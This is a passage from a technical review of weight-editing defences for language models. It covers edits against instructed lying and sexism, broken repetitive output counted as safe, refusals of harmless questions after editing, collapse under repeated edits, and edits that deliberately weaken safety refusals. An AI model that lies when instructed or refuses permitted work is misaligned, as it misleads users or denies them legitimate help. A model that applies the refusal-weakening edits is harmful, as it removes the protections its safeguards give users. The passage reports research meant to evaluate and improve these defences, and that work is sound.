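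Building an edit requires no gradients and takes less than two minutes for a model of 8 billion parameters, but tuning it takes much longer. For lying, the researchers compared 30 combinations of prompt set and strength on each model, which required about 22,000 test answers each time.

### Orders to give sexist answers

For the sexism test, the researchers used 25 questions about gender to build a separate edit for each of five models. In each of the test's 116 new inputs, the system prompt tells the model to answer in a sexist way, and the user asks an ordinary question, such as whether women can be good software architects. The fairness prompt adds a conflicting instruction to the same system prompt, telling the model never to produce sexist content, even if told to. Unlike DINM, which appends an instruction to every query, this edit also works without an added instruction, so the researchers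 can measure its effect separately from the prompt's.

Another model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, judged the answers. The shares of sexist answers were:

| Model | Unedited | Fairness prompt | Edit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84.5% | 37.9% | 32.8% | 5.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.5% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| Falcon3, 3 billion | 50.0% | 23.3% | 21.6% | 14.7% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 72.4% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
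| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 67.2% | 23.3% | 15.5% | 5.2% |
| Average | 57.9% | 30.2% | 24.3% | 11.9% |

The combination did better than the edit alone on every model, by more than chance would explain. It also did better than the prompt alone on every model, though the gap on Falcon3 could be due to chance.

The edit's lead over the prompt is less convincing. It averages 5.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.2, and OLMo 2 is the only individual model with a clear difference. The researchers also chose each edit from 36 settings but tried only one wording of the fairness prompt, so a better prompt might close the gap.

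Human ratings cast some doubt on the size of the improvements. Four people rated samples of 40 answers per condition. Weighted to represent the full test, their ratings classed 53% of answers as sexist without a defence, 48% with the prompt and 38% with the edit. The judge model's figures for the same answers were 55%, 30% and 26%. Both defences therefore seem less effective when people rate the answers, especially the prompt, although each human estimate has a margin of error of 15 to 20 points. Nobody rated answers from the two defences combined, so the 11.9% figure depends entirely on the judge model and may be too low.

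The ratings are evidence against the possibility that the edit scored well by making models produce degenerate text. Human raters found 8 refused or broken answers among the 40 from edited models, compared with 12 for the fairness prompt and 19 for the unedited models.

### Orders to lie

The lying experiments use two benchmarks. LIARS' BENCH has 537 inputs whose system prompt instructs the model to deceive the user about a factual statement. AI Liar has 1,012 general-knowledge questions with instructions to lie. The researchers first recorded the unedited model's answer to each question without the instruction to lie. The honest rate is the share of answers that still match these when the model is told to lie.

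They compared the edit with a prompt demanding honesty and with activation steering. The steering vector, added at a single layer, is the difference between the average hidden states for prompts that ask for lies and prompts that ask for the truth. Each cell gives the honest rate on LIARS' BENCH, then on AI Liar:

| Model | Unedited | Honesty prompt | Steering | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 31.0%, 27.7% | 66.7%, 26.6% | 83.3%, 88.8% | 87.7%, 90.5% |
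| Phi-4-mini | 68.4%, 47.8% | 81.7%, 50.9% | 78.1%, 68.5% | 90.8%, 78.5% |
| Falcon3, 3 billion | 80.9%, 73.3% | 81.9%, 75.2% | 84.2%, 72.4% | 90.8%, 79.0% |
| OLMo 2 | 51.1%, 65.1% | 69.1%, 68.8% | 53.8%, 82.8% | 72.5%, 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 81.7%, 66.5% | 92.7%, 60.7% | 91.1%, 77.5% | 94.4%, 81.7% |

The edit has the highest rate in every row of the main table, but the OLMo row is doubtful. The study reports that the edit averages 84.9% on LIARS' BENCH, but the five rates in the table average 87.2%. The average would be 84.9% if OLMo's rate were about 61%. The appendices report roughly that rate for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo, on which the honesty prompt scores slightly higher than the edit. The main table lists the 7-billion-parameter version, for which a separate comparison of model sizes reports 60.3% for the edit and 77.5% for the prompt.

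The edit outperforms steering, the best alternative overall, by 6.2 points on LIARS' BENCH and 4.6 on AI Liar, according to the study's own averages. On LIARS' BENCH, its lead over the best alternative is statistically clear for Llama, Phi and Falcon3 but not for the other two models.

Much of the edit's lead depends on choosing a different set of prompts for each model. When all five models use the best single set, the lead shrinks to 1.8 points on LIARS' BENCH and disappears on AI Liar. The edit also had about 30 settings to choose from, compared with 15 for steering and three for the honesty prompt. However, the automated grading was biased against the edit. In a sample chosen to include many disputed answers, the grader rated the honesty prompt 28 points more honest than people did, and steering 25 points more, but its ratings of the edit were close to theirs.

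Whether the prompt or the edit works better also depends on the benchmark, most visibly on larger models, so an operator who runs only one test could choose the wrong defence. On Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, the prompt gave 99.0% honest answers on LIARS' BENCH, 1.6 points more than the edit. On AI Liar, the prompt gave 32.9% and the edit 83.0%. On the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the prompt led by 13 points on LIARS' BENCH and trailed by 24 on AI Liar.

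### New formats, documents and conversations

To test how far an edit generalizes beyond the prompts used to make it, the researchers wrote 1,302 facts in seven formats. Six formats varied where the instruction to lie appeared (the system prompt, the user's message or a retrieved document) and how the model had to answer (multiple choice, one word or a paragraph). In the seventh, the conversation already contained a false answer and the user asked again. The researchers built each edit and steering vector from one format and tested it on all seven. The single-turn columns below exclude results where an edit or vector was tested on the format it was built from.

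| Model | Single-turn: unedited | Single-turn: steering | Single-turn: edit | Multi-turn: unedited | Multi-turn: steering | Multi-turn: edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 33.4% | 63.5% | 97.0% | 21.4% | 71.5% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 70.3% | 93.7% | 97.9% | 60.7% | 82.6% | 86.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.9% | 90.5% | 94.6% | 68.0% | 71.9% | 66.2% |
| Falcon3, 3 billion | 84.7% | 86.0% | 93.6% | 58.4% | 52.0% | 51.3% |

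In new single-turn formats, the edit brought all four models within about 3 percentage points of the honest rate they reach when the prompt asks for the truth instead of a lie. It also depended much less than steering on the format used to build it. On Llama, the worst combination of formats gave 89.4% honest answers with the edit and 15.4% with steering. This experiment had no honesty prompt for comparison.

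In multi-turn conversations, the edit greatly increased honest answers from Llama and Qwen2.5 but reduced them from Phi and Falcon3. One explanation is that a model can repeat an earlier false answer to stay consistent, without relying on its response to the order to lie. In a further experiment on Phi, an edit built from prompts that contrast repeating a lie with correcting it raised the multi-turn honest rate from 57.5% to 73.1% but hardly changed the rate on LIARS' BENCH. This supports the explanation and suggests that, at least in Phi, obeying a new order to lie and repeating an old lie involve different weights.

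A separate test hid the order among lines of filler in a retrieved document. The edit beat the best alternative by an average of 7.2 points across five models, but its gain over no defence varied widely. In results for four models, the honest rate rose from 65.9% to 86.8% on Llama, by 8 points on Phi and by 3 points on the smaller Qwen2.5, but did not improve on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

The results for other languages were also mixed. The researchers translated the orders on LIARS' BENCH into Spanish and Chinese but kept the edits built from English prompts. The edited Phi still gave 93% to 94% honest answers, 6 to 8 points more than with the honesty prompt. On Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, the honesty prompt did about 3 points better than the edit, and on the small OLMo 2, both the prompt and steering outperformed the edit.

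*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models lie under pressure. Some of its cases give the model an incentive to lie without ordering it to, and the edit had little effect on honesty in those cases.

Newer steering methods might also have been stronger baselines than the single-layer version. On MASK, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised the honesty of a 70-billion-parameter Llama from 53.6% to 81.2%. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) found that, in six of seven models, spreading the steering over many layers worked better than steering one layer. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tried a multi-layer version on the two lying benchmarks, where their edit still did 4 to 5 points better on average, but they did not repeat the format tests with it.

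### Legitimate requests that resemble the bad ones

The edit can get in the way when a novelist wants a character to say something false. Edits built only from prompts that asked for wrong answers as part of a fictional scenario reduced lying by 22.2 points on average, compared with 13.5 points for edits built from explicit orders to lie. The method seems to pick out the response to any request for a falsehood, even in fiction.

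They tested this with 150 legitimate requests, asking for a story in which a character makes a false claim, a role-play persona who believes it, or an answer that assumes it for the sake of argument. The shares of requests that the models fulfilled were:

| Model | Unedited | Honesty prompt | Steering | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 96.7% | 96.0% | 63.3% | 68.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 88.0% | 75.3% | 86.0% | 78.0% |
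| Falcon3, 3 billion | 82.7% | 74.7% | 78.7% | 70.7% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 70.7% | 69.3% | 76.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 80.7% | 64.0% | 80.7% | 72.7% |

The edit lowered compliance on four of the five models. Compliance fell most on role-play, where Llama's dropped from 98% to 54%. The edited models refused at most 3% of the requests. Much more often, they wrote a response but corrected the false claim, for example by having the character admit that it was untrue. A test that counts only refusals would miss nearly all of this drop in compliance. The honesty prompt also had side effects, which were larger than the edit's on Phi and Qwen2.5.

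The sexism edits made the models worse at following harmless instructions about style, such as talking like a pirate, writing in rhyme or using capital letters. Llama followed 95.8% of these instructions before the edit and 79.2% after it, while Qwen2.5 fell from 87.5% to 66.7%. Each model received only 24 of these instructions, so one answer changes the rate by about 4 points. During tuning, the researchers rejected any edit that lowered this rate by more than 5 points, but the losses on new instructions were still larger than that.

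The sexism edit to Llama also raised the rate at which the model answered honestly when told to lie, from 37.9% to 74.7% on LIARS' BENCH, although none of the prompts used to build the edit mentioned lying. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues conclude that part of what the edit removes is a shared mechanism for following instructions to produce content the model otherwise would not. This would explain both the broad protection and the trouble with prompts involving pirates and novelists.

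The edits moderately reduced performance on tests of general ability. The sexism edits raised perplexity by 4% to 14% and lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points. The lying edits lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.4 points on average, with the largest drop, 8.4 points, on Llama. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions about format, scores fell by 6.2 points with the lying edits, 2.0 with steering and 0.3 with the honesty prompt.

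### Why a prompt and an edit might add up

On sexism, combining the edit with the prompt prevented some failures that neither defence prevented alone. On Llama, the edit alone failed on 38 of the 116 inputs and the prompt alone on 44. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues describe these as largely different inputs, but the two sets share 19, and even unrelated failures would overlap on about 14. If each defence only caught failures the other missed, the combination would still fail on all 19 shared inputs. It failed on only 6 inputs in total, so it succeeded on at least 13 of the 19.

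This is consistent with both defences pushing the model in the same direction, with some inputs needing both. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they combined examples in the prompt with steering vectors. The two effects added up in log-odds, so each one multiplied the odds.

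The same rule can be tested on the sexism results. The odds of a sexist answer from the unedited Llama were about 5.5 to 1. The prompt alone divided these odds by 9, and the edit alone by 11, so together they should divide them by about 100. That gives a rate of 5.2%, which matches the measured rate. Across the five models, the rule predicts an average rate of 10.7%, close to the measured 11.9%. Its largest error is on Falcon3, where it predicts 7.7% and the measured rate was 14.7%.

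A rule for steering may also apply to edits. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Steering Works* that both methods add a change to a layer's output, although only an edit's change depends on the input. They also found that stronger control predictably makes answers less coherent or less useful, whichever method is used.

The side effects of the two defences also add up. Average MMLU accuracy over the five models was 56.0% with no defence, 55.5% with the fairness prompt, 53.3% with the edit and 51.8% with both. The models followed 84.2% of harmless style instructions with no defence, 81.6% with the prompt, 77.5% with the edit and 73.3% with both. On Llama and Falcon3, the combination lowered this rate by about 21 percentage points. The researchers did not tune the combination or put it through the checks that each edit had to pass, so a weaker edit might work better alongside a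 prompt.

The additive pattern did not hold for lying. An edit was tested with an honesty prompt only on Llama, where the combination did no better than the edit alone on either benchmark. This is unsurprising on AI Liar, because the prompt had no effect there even without the edit. But on LIARS' BENCH the prompt alone had more than doubled the honest rate, and by the same calculation the combination should have produced about 97% honest answers. It produced just under 90%, which was within the margin of error of the edit alone.

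The honesty prompt and the lying edit may weaken the same response, in which case adding the second would have little further effect. This is possible in principle, since *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) proves that changes to a transformer's vectors and matrices can reproduce the effect of a prompt. Whether the effects of a prompt and an edit add up therefore has to be measured for each behaviour.

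Using both the prompt and the weight edit makes most sense when an operator controls the model but not everything in its input. The prompt reduced general ability less, while the edit still works if someone removes the prompt. For sexism, combining them also prevented many more bad answers than either did alone, but this result comes from one behaviour, five small models and one prompt wording.

The study leaves out fine-tuning because it requires labelled answers and gradients. This is an important gap, since an operator who can edit weights can usually fine-tune them too. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found that fine-tuning on general honesty data was among the most reliable ways to get truthful answers from Qwen3 models on politically censored topics. The rescaling study also does not compare its method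 with other recent edits such as *Steer2Edit* (2026), which turns steering vectors into weight changes.

It is also uncertain whether the method would work on harmful requests like those in AdvBench or HarmBench. In both of the study's tests, the instruction to misbehave is separate from the question, so the same question can appear with a good instruction and a bad one. But when a user asks where to sell a stolen painting, the question itself is harmful. The paired prompts would have to ask for compliance in one set and refusal in the other, and nobody has yet shown that comparing the two sets would identify useful weights.

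## Damage that weight edits do elsewhere

A safety edit can damage a model's other answers, mainly when the weight change is too large, when it affects too many kinds of input, or when the same model has been edited too many times. Common tests can miss this damage, as question-answering scores did for DINM on Llama 3.

### Broken text that counts as safe

In February 2026, Dong and colleagues checked what DINM's safe answers contained. They edited six open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on 50 inputs from SafeEdit. Each edit took ten training steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which sets how far the weights move at each step.

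Unsafe answers almost disappeared, but most of the models began to repeat themselves. Llama 3, Mistral and Ministral (a newer model from Mistral's developer) produced almost nothing but repetition. One answer was just the word "Car" over and over. Only Qwen2, with 7 billion parameters, gave safe answers without noticeable repetition.

Such text contains nothing harmful, so a safety classifier correctly labels it safe, but that label is not evidence that the model has learned to refuse. Dong and colleagues call this "pseudo-detoxification".

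The repetition probably comes from the size of the weight change. Every token the model generates passes through the edited matrix. If the edit adds a large, nearly constant vector to the block's output, that vector can outweigh the information about what the model has already written. The same token then scores highest at every step.

To test the effect of edit strength, the researchers varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ and the number of steps from 1 to 15. Stronger edits generally left fewer unsafe answers but more repetition. On Mistral, high learning rates removed almost all unsafe answers but made the output highly repetitive. At low rates, adding steps gradually reduced unsafe answers and increased repetition, but the reduction in unsafe answers levelled off while it was still small.

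The other models showed similar trends, as did models edited with FT-M, an improved version of the FT-L method that served as a baseline for DINM. Qwen2 was an exception under DINM, but it too repeated itself when edited with FT-M, so its resistance depends on the method as well as the model.

### Counting broken answers as failures

Dong and colleagues propose a simple correction, which is to count repetitive answers along with unsafe ones:

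failures = unsafe answers + repetitive answers

In an invented example, an edited model responds to 50 harmful requests with 2 unsafe answers, 40 repetitive ones and 8 proper refusals. The usual measure counts the repetitive answers as successes, which gives a defence success rate of 96%. The corrected rate, which counts only proper refusals, is 16%.

Even this count may overstate the successes, because the detector checks only for extreme repetition, such as one word that dominates the answer or a loop at its end. An answer made of varied nonsense would count as a success.

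The correction also changes which settings look best. When the researchers chose settings that minimised failures, the learning rate for Llama 3, Mistral and Ministral was a tenth of the rate in the 50-input test, and Mistral needed only two steps. The tuned settings were also unreliable, because the edits sometimes worked much less well on a different set of inputs than they had during tuning.

Published success rates for DINM are upper limits, and how much they overstate success depends on the model and settings. When Lu and colleagues ran DINM with the settings from its original paper, fluency fell much more on Llama 2 than on Mistral, so there is more reason to doubt the original results for Llama 2 than those for Mistral.

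Some of the safety improvement from weight edits is real. On 100 English test cases, DINM with tuned settings reduced Qwen2's unsafe answers from 84 to 7, according to the automated judge that Dong and colleagues used. Two people who read the same answers counted 88 unsafe ones before the edit and 3 after.

### Refusals of harmless requests

An edit can also produce fluent refusals of harmless requests. After a DINM edit, Llama 2 was asked about the differences between Python and JavaScript. It called the question unreasonable and declined to help. An edited Llama 3 was asked what food to bring to a sick girlfriend. It apologised, refused and then kept repeating the apology, so an edit can be both too broad and too strong.

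These examples come from Lu and colleagues. Their ToxEdit method limits how widely an edit applies by using the edited copy of the matrix only for requests that a classifier marks as harmful. The classifier is a linear support vector machine, which draws a flat boundary between two groups of vectors. Lu and colleagues trained one at each layer, then used the layer where it best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Layers 10 to 15 worked best on all three models, with almost no errors. This agrees with the LED study, in which harmless requests began to differ clearly from harmful ones at around layer 11.

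The table compares ToxEdit with two other editing methods. WISE also stores its edits in a separate copy and trains a router to choose between the copies, but it was designed to correct facts. Each cell gives the average share of safe answers to unfamiliar harmful inputs, then the similarity, out of 100, between answers to harmless instructions before and after the edit.

| Model | FT-L | WISE | ToxEdit |
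|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 90.6%, 64.7 | 78.1%, 61.4 | 98.6%, 95.4 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 74.0%, 76.0 | 57.8%, 75.0 | 98.7%, 98.0 |
| Mistral Instruct, 7 billion | 19.8%, 95.4 | 25.1%, 82.9 | 98.0%, 94.6 |

Of the three, only ToxEdit scores well on both measures for every model. FT-L's similarity of 95.4 on Mistral does not count in its favour, because the edited model was no better protected than the unedited one, which scored 20.6%. WISE's results suggest that a second copy of the matrix helps little unless the router can detect harm.

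ToxEdit's router depends heavily on its training data. Lu and colleagues retrained it on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts from other sources. Llama 3 still gave safe answers to nearly all harmful inputs, but the similarity score for its answers to harmless ones fell from 95 to about 65. They conclude that the method does not depend strongly on a particular dataset. Their conclusion holds for protection against harmful inputs, but the loss of similarity is the side effect that ToxEdit is meant to prevent.

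Llama 2's summarisation score also fell, from 22.3 to 19.4, slightly more than with DINM. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model refused some of the requests. News articles often describe crimes, so a classifier trained on harmful prompts might mistake some articles for harmful requests. Most of the harmless instructions in their printed examples are about subjects such as food or programming. Similarity scores also do not measure how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound suspicious.

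Routing also doesn't prevent an edit from being too strong. Lu and colleagues trained the copy for ten steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, the same settings that made most models repeat themselves in the February 2026 test. When they sent every input through the copy, Llama 3's fluency score on harmless requests fell from 8.07 to 2.47. This copy answers the harmful requests, but the fluency test covers only harmless ones. The refusals printed in the paper read well, though Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the model still sometimes repeats sentences. ToxEdit's 98% may therefore include some broken text, and nobody has recounted the figure.

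A weight edit is harder to confine to its target without a classifier. For example, the rescaling edit of October 2026 also interfered with fiction and harmless instructions about style.

### Ten safety edits in a row

SafeEdit scores are for models with a single edit, but an operator who patches a deployed model would keep the earlier edits and add new ones. Dong and colleagues tested successive edits by drawing ten harmful inputs at random from SafeEdit and using DINM to edit each model for one input at a time. After every edit they tested the model on all ten inputs, again counting both unsafe and repetitive answers. If earlier fixes lasted as new ones were added, the number of failures would fall steadily.

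| Model | Result as edits accumulated |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Failures fell steadily |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | Failures rose again after more than eight edits |
| Ministral, 8 billion | Unsafe answers increased, without noticeable repetition |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Severe repetition |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Severe repetition |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Severe repetition |

Ministral's result differs from the others because its text stayed intact. The later edits seem to have undone the protection from earlier ones, or even weakened refusals the model already had.

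With ten inputs in one random order, a single answer changes the failure rate by ten percentage points, so small changes in the rate mean little. But a dependable method should not depend on a favourable order, and five of the six models had trouble. DELMAN's four successive edits on Llama 2 went better, but that test was shorter, used a different method and happened to use the one model that also coped well here.

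### What repeated fact edits do to a model

Most research on long series of edits concerns edits that correct facts. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied four editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, to GPT-2 XL and two 7-billion-parameter Llama models. They then tested the edited models on eight unrelated tasks, such as summarising conversations, solving mathematics problems and recognising names.

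Performance fluctuated but tended to fall as edits accumulated and as more facts were inserted in a single edit. One method, which changes individual neurons linked to a fact, reduced performance on every task to nearly zero after one edit.

Gu and colleagues measured how much ROME changed the matrix it edits in GPT-2 XL. After one edit, 20% of the weights had changed by more than 7.7% of their original value. After 15 edits, 73% of the weights had changed by that much. They argue that each edit fits its fact too closely and picks up noise that has little to do with the fact, and that these unnecessary changes accumulate.

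RECT tries to limit this damage by keeping only the 40% of changes that are largest relative to the original weights and setting the rest to zero. Models edited this way recalled over 94% as many of the new facts as models edited without RECT, and they did better on most other tasks. Sentiment analysis remained a problem, and RECT's developers did not know whether it would work for longer series of edits. Later tests showed that it does not. After 3,000 edits, Llama 3's general ability was close to zero.

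Safety scores can be misleading in these experiments too. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made series of fact edits and found that most methods preserved general ability for only a few dozen edits. After 10,000 edits, the models answered every input with an empty string or random characters. Scores on two safety-related tests, one about common falsehoods and one about recognising toxic text, fell after dozens of edits but, with many of the methods, rose again at 100. Li and colleagues suspect that the models were so damaged by then that the scores no longer meant much. In both tests, the model chooses between given answers, so even a broken model can score points by chance.

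They also found that models trained to follow instructions lost ability more slowly than the base models they came from. Larger models lost ability more slowly than smaller ones when edited with ROME, but size made little difference with MEMIT. Results from small models therefore cannot be assumed to hold for larger ones, but they cannot be dismissed either.

### When a single edit is enough

Even a single edit can badly damage a model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, used ROME to insert invented facts one at a time from CounterFact, a collection of more than 20,000, and restored the model after each edit. The model collapsed in 77 cases on GPT-2 XL, 85 on GPT-J and 21 on Llama 2. In the worst case on Llama 2, perplexity rose from 37 to 7,751. Accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell from 78% to 51%, where guessing would give 50%.

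These failures are rare. On GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, most involved facts whose subject was a single common word at the start of the sentence. On Llama 2, the subject usually ended with a full stop, as in a name followed by "Jr."

The ROME formula may explain the trouble with common words. ROME divides the weight change by kᵀC⁻¹k, where k is the key and C measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction. If k lies along heavily used directions, this number is small and the weight change is large. Yang and colleagues did find a much larger weight change in a collapsed model than in a stable one, but they left the cause for later work.

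MEMIT does not force an exact match. GPT-2 XL did not collapse after 107 successive MEMIT edits with the difficult facts, but only 23 of the edits worked.

The same series made the model collapse within 60 edits in almost every other combination of model and method. A series of 107 ordinary facts was much less harmful with ROME, which left Llama 2's perplexity almost unchanged. MEMIT raised the perplexity from 37 to 100 and cut the model's accuracy on open factual questions from 18.6% to 1.2%, so a model can lose much of one ability without collapsing.

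Standard checks missed many of these failures. Locality, for example, measures whether the edited model still gives its old answers to unrelated questions. A collapsed GPT-2 XL got a perfect locality score, while a version with almost normal perplexity got zero. Fluency scores based on short word sequences also failed, because nonsense with varied words can score well. Averages also hide the problem, because a few collapsed models barely affect the mean of thousands.

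Yang and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity after each edit, which can be done with as few as 50 sentences. Higher perplexity went with lower scores on every task they tested. This check is useful for safety edits but incomplete, because a model that refuses to discuss cooking might still predict ordinary text well.

### The directions that repeated edits distort

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, offer a more precise account of why long series do so much damage. They apply singular value decomposition, the technique behind ProFS, to the weight matrix itself, splitting it into a sum of simple parts:

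W = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each part measures how much of the direction v_i the input contains, multiplies that amount by σ_i and produces output in the direction u_i. The parts with the largest σ_i influence the output most, and their directions are called dominant.

The researchers rebuilt the MLP matrices of Llama 3 from only their largest singular components. Components whose singular values made up 5% of the total recovered 63% of the model's performance on tests of language understanding. The researchers then added random changes of equal overall size to different groups of singular directions. Changes to the dominant directions reduced performance sharply, while changes to the weakest ones had little effect. Much of the model's general ability therefore depends on a small set of directions that are easy to disrupt.

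Next, they made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds of 100. Performance was stable at first, fell rapidly after round 10 and had almost vanished by round 20. Over the same period, the dominant directions rotated until they were nearly at right angles to the originals. The timing does not match perfectly, because the overall similarity of the dominant part fell most sharply after about round 15. The random changes are better evidence that disturbing these directions causes the loss of ability.

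Their remedy, REVIVE, filters the weight change from any editing method before adding it to the matrix:

1. Write the change in terms of the original directions: ΔW = Σ α_ij u_i v_jᵀ, summed over all pairs i and j.
2. Find the smallest number k of parts whose σ_i add up to a chosen share τ of the total.
3. Set α_ij to zero wherever i or j is k or less, and apply what remains.

For example, if a matrix has two parts, with σ_1 = 9 and σ_2 = 1, and τ is 0.9, the first part alone reaches 90% of the total, so k is 1. Of the four numbers α_11, α_12, α_21 and α_22, only α_22 remains, so the edit can no longer respond to the dominant input direction or write to the dominant output direction. A real matrix has thousands of directions, which leaves more room for the edit.

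After 10,000 edits to Llama 3, models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their performance on the language tests. Without REVIVE, performance fell to nearly zero by 3,000 edits with MEMIT and by 8,000 with AlphaEdit, a stronger method. REVIVE also helped the model retain the new facts. Adding it to MEMIT raised the success rate on CounterFact from 62% to 96%. In GPT-J, one measure of the size of an edited matrix grew from 106 to 20,947 over 10,000 MEMIT edits, but only to 163 with REVIVE.

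Other work in 2026 shows that collapse is not an unavoidable result of making many fact edits:

- *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that earlier methods brought language-test scores close to zero within about 4,000 edits, while its own method avoided collapse over 20,877.
- *HiEdit* (2026) adapts which parts of the model each edit changes, and kept general ability close to that of the unedited model in tests of up to 20,000 edits.
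- *EngramEdit* (2026) changes stored vectors for particular short word sequences instead of a shared matrix. Its model retained over 96% of its average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits.
- *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) gives an update rule that produces exactly the same model as inserting all the edits so far in one batch. This removes the extra damage from making them one at a time, though not any damage from the batch itself.

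### From facts to safety

It is uncertain how much of this progress applies to safety edits. A fact edit should change only the answer to one question, however the user words it, whereas a safety edit has to work on requests that its developer never saw. Methods that confine an edit more tightly may therefore make a safety edit protect against fewer of those requests.

In the two-part example, REVIVE's filter would delete an edit whose key lay entirely along the dominant input direction. A safety edit that responds to many kinds of text might depend on such directions more than an edit about one person's profession does. If so, the filter would preserve the model but remove the defence. Zhang and colleagues tested the filter only on factual edits, but it works on any weight change, so it would be easy to try on DINM.

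The number of edits also differs. Few operators would need 10,000 safety edits, so a collapse after 3,000 may never matter to them. The trouble that Dong and colleagues saw within ten edits is much more relevant. DINM trains a whole matrix to produce a complete refusal, which may disturb the model more than inserting a new word for someone's profession. Better settings might also solve much of the problem, since nobody has combined DINM with the newer methods for long series of edits.

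Finally, the fact-editing studies mostly test general ability with questions that have short answers. A good score on these tests does not show that a model can still hold a conversation or tell a harmless question that sounds suspicious from a harmful one. Anyone adapting these methods would need to test the edited model directly on harmless requests.

### Edits that make a model less safe

Editing can also weaken the refusals that a model learned in training. In *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) tested whether one deliberately chosen edit on a sensitive topic could do this. They edited the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 separately for each of six topics, including hate speech, misinformation and weapons. They then asked new harmful questions on the same topic and on other topics, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers.

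Averaged over the six topics, the share of harmful answers rose from 28.5% to 58.7% on the edited topic, but only from 31.4% to 33.8% on other topics. MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of its original 46.9%, so an operator who checked only general ability would have missed this increase.

The size of the effect depended on the model. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 33% of answers on the edited topic went from acceptable to harmful, compared with 13% for the 13-billion-parameter version. The average rate of harmful answers rose from 16% to 24% for Google's Gemma but only from 30% to 33% for Mistral, whose rate fell on some topics. Each topic had only 41 to 83 questions, and the main results use one randomly chosen edit per topic, so the differences between topics are uncertain.

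These edits were designed to test the model's safeguards, so they do not show that routine factual corrections would have the same effect. Li and colleagues' study is closer to routine use, but it did not measure refusals. Together, the two studies are a good reason to repeat safety tests after any edit, even one unrelated to safety. The tests should include the topic of the edit, because Hazra and colleagues found that most of the damage was there, and a broad average could hide it.

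### Nine languages

Translating a request into another language is a demanding test of whether an edit changes the model's response to harm or only to certain English words. Dong and colleagues translated 100 test cases from English into Spanish, French, Chinese, Bengali, Hindi, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese. They first edited and tested each model in the same language, then ran a separate experiment in which they edited it in English and tested it in the other languages.

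Editing in English gave most models little protection in other languages. The main exception was again Qwen2 with DINM, which kept much of its protection. Editing in the test language did not reliably solve the problem. DINM had a much weaker effect on the other models, particularly in Bengali and Hindi, and in some languages it made Ministral less safe than before. FT-M also reduced safety in several cases.

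The Qwen2 results for English and Chinese can be compared in more detail. The counts are of unsafe answers out of 100 and exclude repetitive ones.

| Method | Language of the edit | Language of the test | Unsafe before | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINM | English | English | 84 | 7 |
| DINM | Chinese | Chinese | 86 | 5 |
| DINM | English | Chinese | 86 | 3 |
| FT-M | English | English | 84 | 31 |
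| FT-M | Chinese | Chinese | 86 | 82 |
| FT-M | English | Chinese | 86 | 41 |

With DINM, the English edit protected Chinese users as well as the Chinese edit did. With FT-M, it protected them far better, because the Chinese edit barely worked. Dong and colleagues chose each method's settings using English inputs, and these settings may not suit Chinese edits. Some of the apparent improvement with FT-M may also be due to repetition, which this method caused in Qwen2.

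The differences between models may be due to how much their keys for the same request overlap across languages. An English edit will affect a Hindi request only if the model represents that request much like its English equivalent at the edited layer. The study did not measure this overlap.

The findings for less common languages are also less certain. A model translated the test cases, and people checked the safety judge's verdicts only for English and Chinese. The judge agreed with the human reviewers at least 95% of the time, but it may be less accurate in Bengali or Hindi.

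An operator could try to protect each language with its own edit. For the nine languages in this study, this would take at least nine edits to the same model, and even Qwen2 began to lose protection after more than eight edits.

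## Whether edits remove harmful behaviour or leave it reachable

A weight edit can seem more permanent than a safety prompt or ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues argued this for DINM, which trains one MLP matrix on a single example. They claimed that DINM partly erases the harmful parts of a model, while fine-tuning bypasses them and leaves them where a new attack prompt may reach them.

We can test whether a defence removes harmful behaviour partly because an MLP block's output is a weighted sum of values. Suppose one value pushes the model towards an insult. A defence can keep that value's coefficient low, change the value itself, or add an opposing push from elsewhere. Only changing the value removes anything, and a safety prompt cannot change it. Fine-tuning and weight edits could do any of the three.

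### What preference training leaves in place

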